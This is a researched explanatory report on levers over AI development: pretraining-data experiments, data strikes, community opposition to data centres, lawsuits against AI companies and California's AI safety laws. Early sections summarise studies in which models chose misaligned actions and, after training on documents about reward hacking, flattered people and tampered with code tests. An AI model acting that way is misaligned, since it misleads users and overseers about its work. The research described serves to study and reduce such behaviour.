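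Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned (against what the AI's developers or users wanted). Some scenarios resembled those in the invented documents, and others came from textbooks the researchers had set aside.

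| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect. They often described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, so the model learned about the temptation as well as the right choice.

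Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, though some models given the bad stories only near the end of their initial training stayed more misaligned. The benefit of the good stories lasted through the further training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set of scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

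An earlier Anthropic experiment, published in January 2025, also found that later training removed only part of the effect. Researchers trained a model on invented documents that discussed, but did not demonstrate, Claude's supposed habit of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The model became more likely to flatter people and sometimes tampered with tests meant to check its code. Ordinary safety training eliminated the most serious behaviour but left some subtler effects.

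These experiments are good evidence that writing about AI can affect a model, but they give campaigners little reason to keep quiet. Adding a huge number of stories about AI behaving badly raised misaligned choices by only six points on one set of scenarios and not at all on the other. Tice's models were also small, answered multiple-choice questions and went through simpler safety training than a leading developer would use. A model that chooses the right answer on a test might still behave badly when doing a real task where it can cheat.

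### Who decides what a model reads?

Tice and colleagues had control over the training text that the public lacks. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training data, and they replaced these with other documents. They used AI models to write nearly 15 million new ones. Even the smaller batches they added late in training contained about 500 million tokens, or word fragments, roughly as much text as 3,750 long novels. An outside group called Hyperstition contributed hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI to some of the experiments, but those stories reached the models because the researchers chose to use them.

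A developer that didn't want such stories could filter them out. A hidden signal would be harder to remove, but it is useless as a threat while it stays secret. Once a group announces what it has done and asks for a concession, the developer knows what to look for. Vincent and colleagues point out that if the developer finds the altered data and deletes it, the group has achieved no more than it would have with a data strike.

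A data strike needs no cooperation from the developer, but it hurts only if the developer can't get similar data elsewhere or generate its own. Developers can probably replace essays about common subjects more easily than today's news, specialists' judgements and medical records, which AI models can't invent reliably. Publishers, employers and hospitals control most of this harder-to-replace material, so the people who produce it usually need a contract or a law before they can withhold it.

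## Can communities stop data centres, and does that slow AI?

AI developers can often replace a lost source of data, but they need data centres to train and run their models. A data centre needs land, electricity, permits and usually water. In the US, state and local authorities usually decide where data centres can go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Many of those authorities are accountable to the people who will live near them.

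The largest projects are also hard to hide. Project Bolt, a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania, could cover 700 acres, contain 18 buildings and cost $15 billion. Local Progress, a network of left-leaning local officials, argues that technology companies count on getting approval before residents have worked out what a project will cost them. Its guide for opponents, *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), therefore advises councils to replace quick approvals with stricter standards.

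| What the company needs | Who can refuse | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The owner, sometimes a public body | Press the owner not to sell or lease it |
| Permission to build | A council or county board | Speak at hearings, ask for a moratorium or force a local vote |
| A power connection | The utility, under state regulators | Object to new lines and to who pays for them |
| Water and sewage | A local water board | Ask the board not to supply the site |
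| Permits for generators | Usually a state environmental agency | Object to the air pollution |
| Tax breaks | A council or state legislature | Campaign against them |

A refusal at any of these points can stop a project or make it more expensive. Communities have no similar leverage over software, because a company can release a new model without needing anything from a county.

### From proposal to defeat

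A Canadian company called Green Data wanted to build a data centre and solar array on 10,000 acres in a small New Mexico county. News From The States reports that neither the company nor its chief executive had ever built a data centre.

The company first needed land, which it hoped to get through a partnership with the local university, New Mexico Tech. Residents could press the university to withdraw or the county commissioners to adopt a moratorium. Gabe Vasquez, a member of Congress, urged the commissioners to adopt one, and they did. If they had refused, residents could still have objected to the project's water supply and grid connection, or tried to vote the commissioners out.

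New Mexico Tech then ended the deal, largely because it didn't have enough contiguous land. The moratorium may have made that decision easier, but the company was inexperienced and had no suitable site, so the project might well have failed anyway. Listing it among the projects that communities have stopped could therefore overstate the community's influence.

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, plan a data centre in Ypsilanti, Michigan. The university is largely exempt from local zoning because it is a state institution, so local officials targeted the project's power and water supply instead. In August 2026, the township's trustees voted for a six-month moratorium on large electrical expansions. The water board said it wouldn't serve data centres for up to a year.

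The university has nevertheless confirmed that it will build, according to *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two campaigners. The local measures expire within a year, and the university can probably wait that long because it has a national laboratory as its partner.

Opposition to a data centre can continue after it is approved. Brennan (2026), in *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center*, describes how Imperial County approved a million-square-foot data centre, which would be the largest in California, and then turned against it. But reversing an approval is riskier for a county than refusing it in the first place, because the company may sue.

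### How many projects have communities stopped?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided nearly 40 local ballot measures on data centres. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, as Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centre development. More than half the measures came from citizens rather than elected officials.

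The totals depend on when and how people counted. Whalen (*Voters across the country reject data centers*, 2026) reports that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading on election night, with roughly a dozen places still to announce results. Ruddock (*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026) puts the number of states at 13.

The measures also differed in strength. According to Whalen, some only limited energy use or required a public vote before construction, and others only advised officials to restrict data centres. Advisory votes can put pressure on a council, but they don't block construction. Mahoney therefore overstates the results in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned projects.

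Some of the most durable restrictions may be in Ohio, where ten cities and villages changed their charters with help from the group Conserve Ohio. A charter works like a local constitution, so a council generally can't change it without asking voters again. The New Orleans council, by contrast, could reverse its ban on police facial recognition without a public vote, and did so within two years.

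These places don't represent the whole country, because somebody had already organised a vote in each of them. But national opinion has also moved against data centres. In a poll described in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

Besides ballot measures, opposition includes moratoriums, which councils can adopt without a public vote. Moratoriums are difficult to count because they expire, some after only 60 days, so a running total of all those adopted will soon exceed the number in force.

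Private organisations keep the best-known tallies of projects affected by local opposition. Data Center Watch, which the AI security company 10a Labs runs, compiles its tally from public sources. It counted $18 billion of projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion that they had delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, a total of $64 billion. Its total for the next three months was $98 billion. Heatmap, an energy news outlet that also sells data on local opposition, counted at least 25 projects that companies cancelled in 2025 after facing it. Together, those projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity.

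Totals that include delayed projects can exaggerate what opponents have achieved. If a council holds up a $10 billion project for three months, the whole $10 billion goes into the total, even if the company later builds everything it planned. The council may not have caused the delay, either. Research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026), found waits of four to seven years for new grid connections in crowded areas. A six-month moratorium does little to delay a project that already has to wait five years for electricity.

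Companies also apply for several sites when they intend to build on only one, so some blocked projects would not have been built anyway. The totals can also be too low, because they leave out projects that a company never proposed because it expected local opposition.

### Are people objecting to AI or to the building?

Whalen lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland among opponents' concerns, all of which would also apply to a large factory. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. In Texas, the organiser Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural voters resented the state for giving billions to data centres while closing their schools for lack of money.

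Other opponents object to AI itself. In These Times describes young people protesting about chatbots, job prospects and the use of AI in deportations, and a high school student who worries about AI in her classroom co-wrote the article. Protesters in Ypsilanti chanted that they didn't want the data centre "anywhere". They also objected to nuclear weapons research, so we can't tell from the chant how many of them would oppose an ordinary AI data centre in another state.

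The ballot results can't show why people oppose data centres, since someone who wants lower bills and someone who wants to stop superintelligence would vote the same way. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show which one mattered to them.

The difference matters when a company offers a compromise. If it pays for the power lines or installs quieter cooling, a campaign that depends on people worried about bills and noise could quickly lose most of its members.

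### Has the opposition slowed AI?

The cancelled projects are large compared with what the industry has already built. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts. The 4.7 gigawatts of cancelled projects that Heatmap counted would have added about 16% to that. But those projects would have opened over several years, and some of the capacity would have gone to computing other than AI.

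The 2025 cancellations look much smaller beside the projects companies still want to build. According to the Berkeley figures Gibbs cites, companies had proposed 32.2 gigawatts in Pennsylvania, 30.2 in Texas and 24.9 in Virginia by September 2026. The cancellations equal about 5% of the 87.3 gigawatts proposed in those three states. Companies won't build all of these projects, but they have plenty of other sites to try.

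Chip sales provide a more direct test, because developers buy chips to use them. "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but the slowdown came before most of the local fights, and sales kept growing quickly as the opposition spread. If councils were already a major obstacle to AI, we would expect to see some sign of it in chip sales.

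That doesn't prove the opposition had no effect, since sales might have grown even faster without it. Epoch's data also run only to mid-2026. Many of the chips sold by then were going into buildings that councils had approved a year or more earlier, so any effect of the November votes will take time to appear.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much opponents would have to stop. Suppose they permanently remove a fixed share of the new capacity that would otherwise open, and the rest keeps doubling every nine months. The industry reaches any given level of new capacity later by:

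delay in months = 9 × log₂(1 / (1 − share removed))

| Share of new capacity removed | Delay |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 3.7 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

Stopping a tenth of new data centres worldwide would therefore delay AI by about six weeks. The effect would be much greater if opposition reduced the growth rate. If annual capacity additions doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, they would increase 8-fold over three years rather than about 16-fold. A lasting shortage of sites or power could slow growth in this way, although Epoch's figures show no sign of this yet.

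Councils also control land and electricity rather than computing power. A developer can put newer chips in an old building and get more computing from the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips ("Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...", November 2026).

Opponents might have more influence over one developer than over the whole industry. "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. A company that plans to train its next model at a single site of that size could lose months if it lost the site. But its rivals would carry on, so the main result might be a change in which company leads.

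### What happens to a blocked project?

A company that loses in one county can try another. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, opposes moratoriums, arguing in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that they push projects to the places with the lowest standards, and probably into communities with "the least ability to push back". Law360's *How Attorneys Get Data Centers Built Off The Beaten Path* reports that developers may also be able to avoid a slow rezoning process by building in remote areas.

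Sometimes a project can go ahead on the same site after a city rejects it. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against annexing the site of a data centre called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The company kept the site, which remained outside the city, and redesigned the data centre to use air cooling. By December, state regulators had approved the project's power supply. As with Google's project in Uruguay, opponents protected the water supply but didn't stop the data centre.

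Companies can also get around local opposition by building on federal land. They have proposed at least 17 data centre campuses on public land in six western states, according to Groetzinger (2026) in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*. Her employer, the Center for Western Priorities, campaigns against these projects. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on such land by amending an existing permission, without a public comment period (Groetzinger, 2026, *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*).

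Companies could also build abroad, which the Congressional Research Service considers possible if American electricity runs short. Moving overseas is slower than moving to another county, because a developer needs enough power there and may need permission to export the best chips. But a data centre abroad is no better than an American one for campaigners who want to slow AI everywhere.

A company can bypass the local utility by generating its own power. In Homer City, Pennsylvania, developers plan to build 4.5 gigawatts of gas turbines. According to the Congressional Research Service, some developers have reported that building their own plants would be quicker than connecting to the grid because they avoid some of the rules for utilities. This weakens the leverage communities have through the utility, but gas turbines need air permits and give neighbours a new reason to object. Mahoney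 traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site.

Companies can also offer money. Heinrich's office estimates that a new federal law will make data centres contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over the next decade, around $35 billion more than under earlier policy. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) attributes the estimate to the consultancy Grid Strategies. The extra $3.5 billion a year, spread across the industry, is less than a quarter of what Project Bolt alone would cost. Paying it is far cheaper than not building, so the industry can afford this concession. It could protect households from higher bills without slowing AI's growth.

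### Why industry and unions want to build

Supporters argue that data centres bring jobs, investment and tax revenue. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, a 2024 study by the legislature's auditors found that building a typical data centre can employ about 1,500 people at its peak, but running it takes only about 50. Construction unions therefore have a strong reason to support a steady supply of new projects.

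Data centres can bring in substantial tax revenue. In the five Virginia localities with the most established industry, the auditors found that data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. A county that refuses them may have to raise other taxes or spend less on schools. But states often give some of the money back through tax breaks. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost $3.3 billion.

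Supporters also say that refusing data centres would end the country's lead in AI. Groetzinger quotes Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma, a former pipeline executive, who told colleagues that this lead would go "right out the door" without faster permits. Refusing might not slow the technology, even if losing the lead appeals to people who think AI is developing too fast. Other countries could build the data centres instead, and Americans could lose the jobs and their influence over safety.

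### What the new federal law leaves to local government

On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is meant to speed up permits for power lines, pipelines and other projects. According to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026), business groups, fossil fuel and renewable energy companies and many influential unions supported it. Many large environmental groups opposed it, and tribes objected to losing some of their role in reviews of historic sites.

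Opponents tried to use the unpopularity of data centres against the bill, and a leaked transcript cited by Heatmap shows that they planned this message within hours of the bill's release. Supporters replied that the bill would make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that companies would have to supply power, put up capital and make sure that local electricity prices didn't rise (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). Public anger may have made those terms more attractive to politicians, but it didn't stop a law that should also help companies to build.

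The law affects projects that need a federal permit or use federal land or money. Federal agencies must still review many of these under the National Environmental Policy Act, and courts have been able to halt projects when those reviews were inadequate. The law stops courts from halting a project for violating that act, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026). This removes one of the main ways to stop a data centre on public land. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had proposed banning data centres there, but the senators managing the debate left his amendment off their list of votes.

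Local governments appear to keep most of their authority over data centres on private land. The provisions that Geman and The Salt Lake Tribune describe deal with federal decisions and don't override local zoning. A county should therefore still be able to refuse a rezoning application, and a water board to refuse to supply a site. Local governments may have less influence over the power lines a data centre needs, because the law expands federal authority to approve large transmission projects.

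States have historically overseen how data centres connect to the grid. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission declined to take over the process, according to Latitude Media. The new law directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and grid upgrades, but Edwards notes that states could use the revenue to reduce other customers' bills.

Congress could later bar local governments from banning data centres. Groetzinger reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, warned against local moratoriums while promoting the bill. State legislatures could also block local bans, since local governments get most of their zoning powers from the state. A town that passes a ban may soon have to defend it in the state legislature, where the companies and construction unions have more influence than at a council meeting.

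## Can lawsuits force changes that companies refuse?

Someone with a legal claim can take a developer to court even if most politicians side with the industry. The court can order the developer to pay damages or change what it does. Before a trial, the plaintiff can demand the developer's internal documents. The developer may settle early to avoid all three.

Damages make harmful conduct more expensive, but a rich company can pay them and carry on. A court order to change that conduct puts more pressure on the company, because disobeying it risks further fines. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* uses cases about tobacco, opioids, e-cigarettes and civil rights to argue that damages alone are unlikely to make chatbot users safer, and that lasting reform typically needs court orders too. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that helped to write the report, represents families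 suing AI companies and so has a reason to favour strong remedies.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over material it would never publish. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers and authors parts of its president's journal and 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). But the public doesn't necessarily see what the opposing lawyers see. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) notes that traffic figures and revenue comparisons were blacked out in the public versions of later filings in the case.

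### Who can sue?

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs "standing", which means that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court let only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses claim damages for the false label.

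This rule is easier to meet when the harm is to a particular person. Parents whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot have an obvious injury, though they still have to prove that the chatbot caused it. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction shares that danger with everybody else, and the harm hasn't happened yet. A federal judge would probably dismiss the extinction case without considering whether the fear was justified.

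State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can avoid part of this problem because consumer protection laws let them sue on the public's behalf. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. Most attorneys general are elected, so campaigners who can't sue a company themselves can press their attorney general to do it.

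### What authors won from Anthropic

In 2024, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had broken the law by taking millions of books from pirate websites.

Alsup also let the three authors represent other copyright owners, and the case eventually covered about 482,000 books. US law normally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, with the highest awards for deliberate infringement. Anthropic therefore faced possible damages of about $360 million to $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

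Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known US copyright settlement. Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books by then, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to delete or retrain any models. The case made piracy expensive, but under Alsup's ruling a developer can still buy a printed book, scan it and train on the scan even if the author objects. Anthropic could also afford to pay, since it announced $13 billion of new investment in the week the settlement's terms became public.

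### The New York Times against OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on them. Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the case but refused to dismiss it, according to *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (Allyn, 2025).

In September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide the central questions without a trial. The answers depend largely on "fair use", an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Whether it applies depends partly on whether the copy serves a new purpose and harms the market for the original. According to PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both counts could be right, since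 the first covers ChatGPT's output and the second covers the material that went into it.

The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI, telling Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organisations reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not ruled by early November, almost three years after the New York Times sued.

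A win for OpenAI against the New York Times would weaken publishers that refuse its crawlers in the hope of selling a licence. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) points out that a win for the newspaper could threaten the whole industry's business models. But most publishers that have settled with AI companies have wanted payment, so even a defeat for OpenAI might affect the models less than it affects who gets paid.

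### Deaths and injuries

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that other families accused the platform of showing children sexual content or encouraging self-harm and violence. In May 2025, a judge let Garcia's case proceed and said she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

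Three months later, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but didn't end them. OpenAI replied that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both companies changed their products after families sued:

| Company | Lawsuit | Later change | Time between them |
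|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, October 2024 | Announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s, 29 October 2025 | About a year |
| OpenAI | Raine, 26 August 2025 | Published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve | Same day |
| OpenAI | Raine, 26 August 2025 | Introduced parental controls, 29 September 2025 | About five weeks |
| OpenAI | Seven more suits over GPT-4o, November 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | About three months |

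The order of events doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the changes. OpenAI already had newer models when it removed GPT-4o. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that Character.AI acted under pressure from lawmakers as well as families. The company announced its ban the day after two senators proposed outlawing AI companions for minors. The lawsuits probably added to that political pressure, because they brought the children's conversations to the attention of reporters and politicians.

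Parental controls are the most plausible direct effect of the lawsuits, because OpenAI introduced them quickly and they addressed a complaint central to the news coverage. They were a small concession compared with delaying a model. Character.AI made a larger concession by restricting its young users, but Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, told Fortune (2025) that the company still hadn't dealt with the design features that make children and adults emotionally dependent on its chatbots.

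In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, without disclosing terms or admitting liability, according to Particle.news' *Google and Character.AI Reach Settlements in Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. A grieving family has good reasons to accept money and avoid a trial. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies promised any safety changes, and the next family to sue can't rely on a verdict from these cases.

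The lawsuits against OpenAI could force such a change. The families suing use product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, and argue that ChatGPT's design was unreasonably dangerous. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen cases might soon become 50 or more and could take years to resolve. In September, people who were present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed another 30 complaints, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

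### Did the lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in its filings it attributed this only partly to the families' lawsuits. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that the company listed legal costs among the causes but admitted that its business was unsustainable without them. It had more than $50 million of debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini.

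The platform will probably keep running after the company is gone. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform in December with a bid of more than $32 million. It also announced that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A judge is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

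In the planned sale of Character.ai, the buyer would receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not those of under-18s. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for the sale of user data, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the draft contract. The buyer says it will maintain the platform's safety standards. But the restriction on minors began as company policy, so a new owner could drop it unless a court or law requires otherwise.

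Bankruptcy also makes it harder for injured people to collect. It normally pauses private lawsuits, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to share what is left with the company's other creditors.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Outsiders had more influence over who controls OpenAI, even without a court verdict. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. In December 2024, it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Under this proposal, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company.

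Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was already suing to stop its shift to a for-profit structure. The judge refused to pause the plan but offered a faster trial, which she set for spring 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025). Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief arguing that removing the nonprofit's control would violate the company's mission.

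Most other critics couldn't sue, because enforcing a charity's purpose is mainly the job of state attorneys general. They therefore lobbied the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Dozens of California charities asked for the nonprofit's assets to be protected. Former employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter asking the two officials to keep the nonprofit in charge.

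In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead that October, on conditions that included these:

- The nonprofit can remove the company's directors as well as appoint them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
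- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair can't sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to how it is governed.

This is the clearest case so far of outsiders making a leading developer give up something it wanted. The campaigners supplied arguments and publicity, but the attorneys general had the legal power to sue. A long fight could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, which the investment company SoftBank could withhold if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025.

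OpenAI still got much of what it wanted. Investors no longer face a cap on their returns, and the nonprofit owned only about 26% of the company after the restructuring. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so to stop a release, they may have to overrule a decision they made as company directors.

Litigation also gave OpenAI a way to put pressure on its critics. During Musk's case, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its plans, including the Midas Project, and demanded information about their funding to find out whether Musk was backing them. A group with a few staff may struggle to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand, even if it has nothing to hide.

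### Do courts make poor technology policy?

AI companies argue that courts shouldn't hold them responsible for what their users do. A woman sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is also hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. ChatGPT has so many users that many of them will die by suicide, including some it helped and some whose deaths had nothing to do with it.

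A broader objection is that a judge sees one dispute at a time and hears mainly from the people in it. If a court punishes a developer because its chatbot discussed suicide, developers might make their chatbots end every such conversation, including those that comfort people who have nobody else to talk to and no part in the lawsuit. Lawsuits also move slowly, so a jury may judge a model that its developer has already withdrawn.

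Judges may be wary of ordering broad changes even after a company loses in court. After a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, the state asked for extensive changes to Facebook and Instagram, and the judge warned the state's lawyers against "overreach", according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for May 5, 2026* (2026).

Families often sue because legislators have done nothing, and a legislature that dislikes a ruling can usually change the law. Courts can also get more detail than a legislative hearing, because they can compel evidence and let each side question the other's experts. A settlement can include specific safety rules. Meta's settlement with a group of states created binding protections for young users, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design*, although important decisions remain about how to implement and evaluate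 them.

Lawsuits are least useful against the catastrophes that most worry some campaigners. Nobody can claim damages for a disaster that hasn't happened, and afterwards the company may not have enough money to pay. Suppose a developer with $100 million in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose at most $100 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. Fear of being sued gives it no reason to spend more than $1 million on prevention.

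As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still has money, but only if a near miss injures someone enough for them to sue.

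## Can voters and campaigners win AI laws that the industry opposes?

A law can make developers take precautions before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit is usually possible only after an injury. Campaigners have won such laws in California and New York. Both laws apply to the companies that train the most powerful models and require much less of them than the bill campaigners started with.

### A veto and a second attempt in California

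That bill was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee them.

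The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after Wiener accepted several, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

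Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53. By then, experts convened by Newsom had recommended more openness about risks, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built the new bill around those ideas and dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the board. The state Senate passed an early version 37–0, with Republican votes, and the Assembly passed the final one 45–7. Anthropic endorsed it, but CalChamber, TechNet and other business groups still opposed it.

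Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain why he changed his mind. He had criticised SB 1047 for picking out models by computing power, and SB 53 does that too. The larger difference is in what the bills would require of companies. Wiener had greatly reduced what Luders calls the concession cost.

### What SB 53 makes developers do

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

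- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and state how far outsiders took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
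- let staff who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, without punishing those who go to the authorities

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

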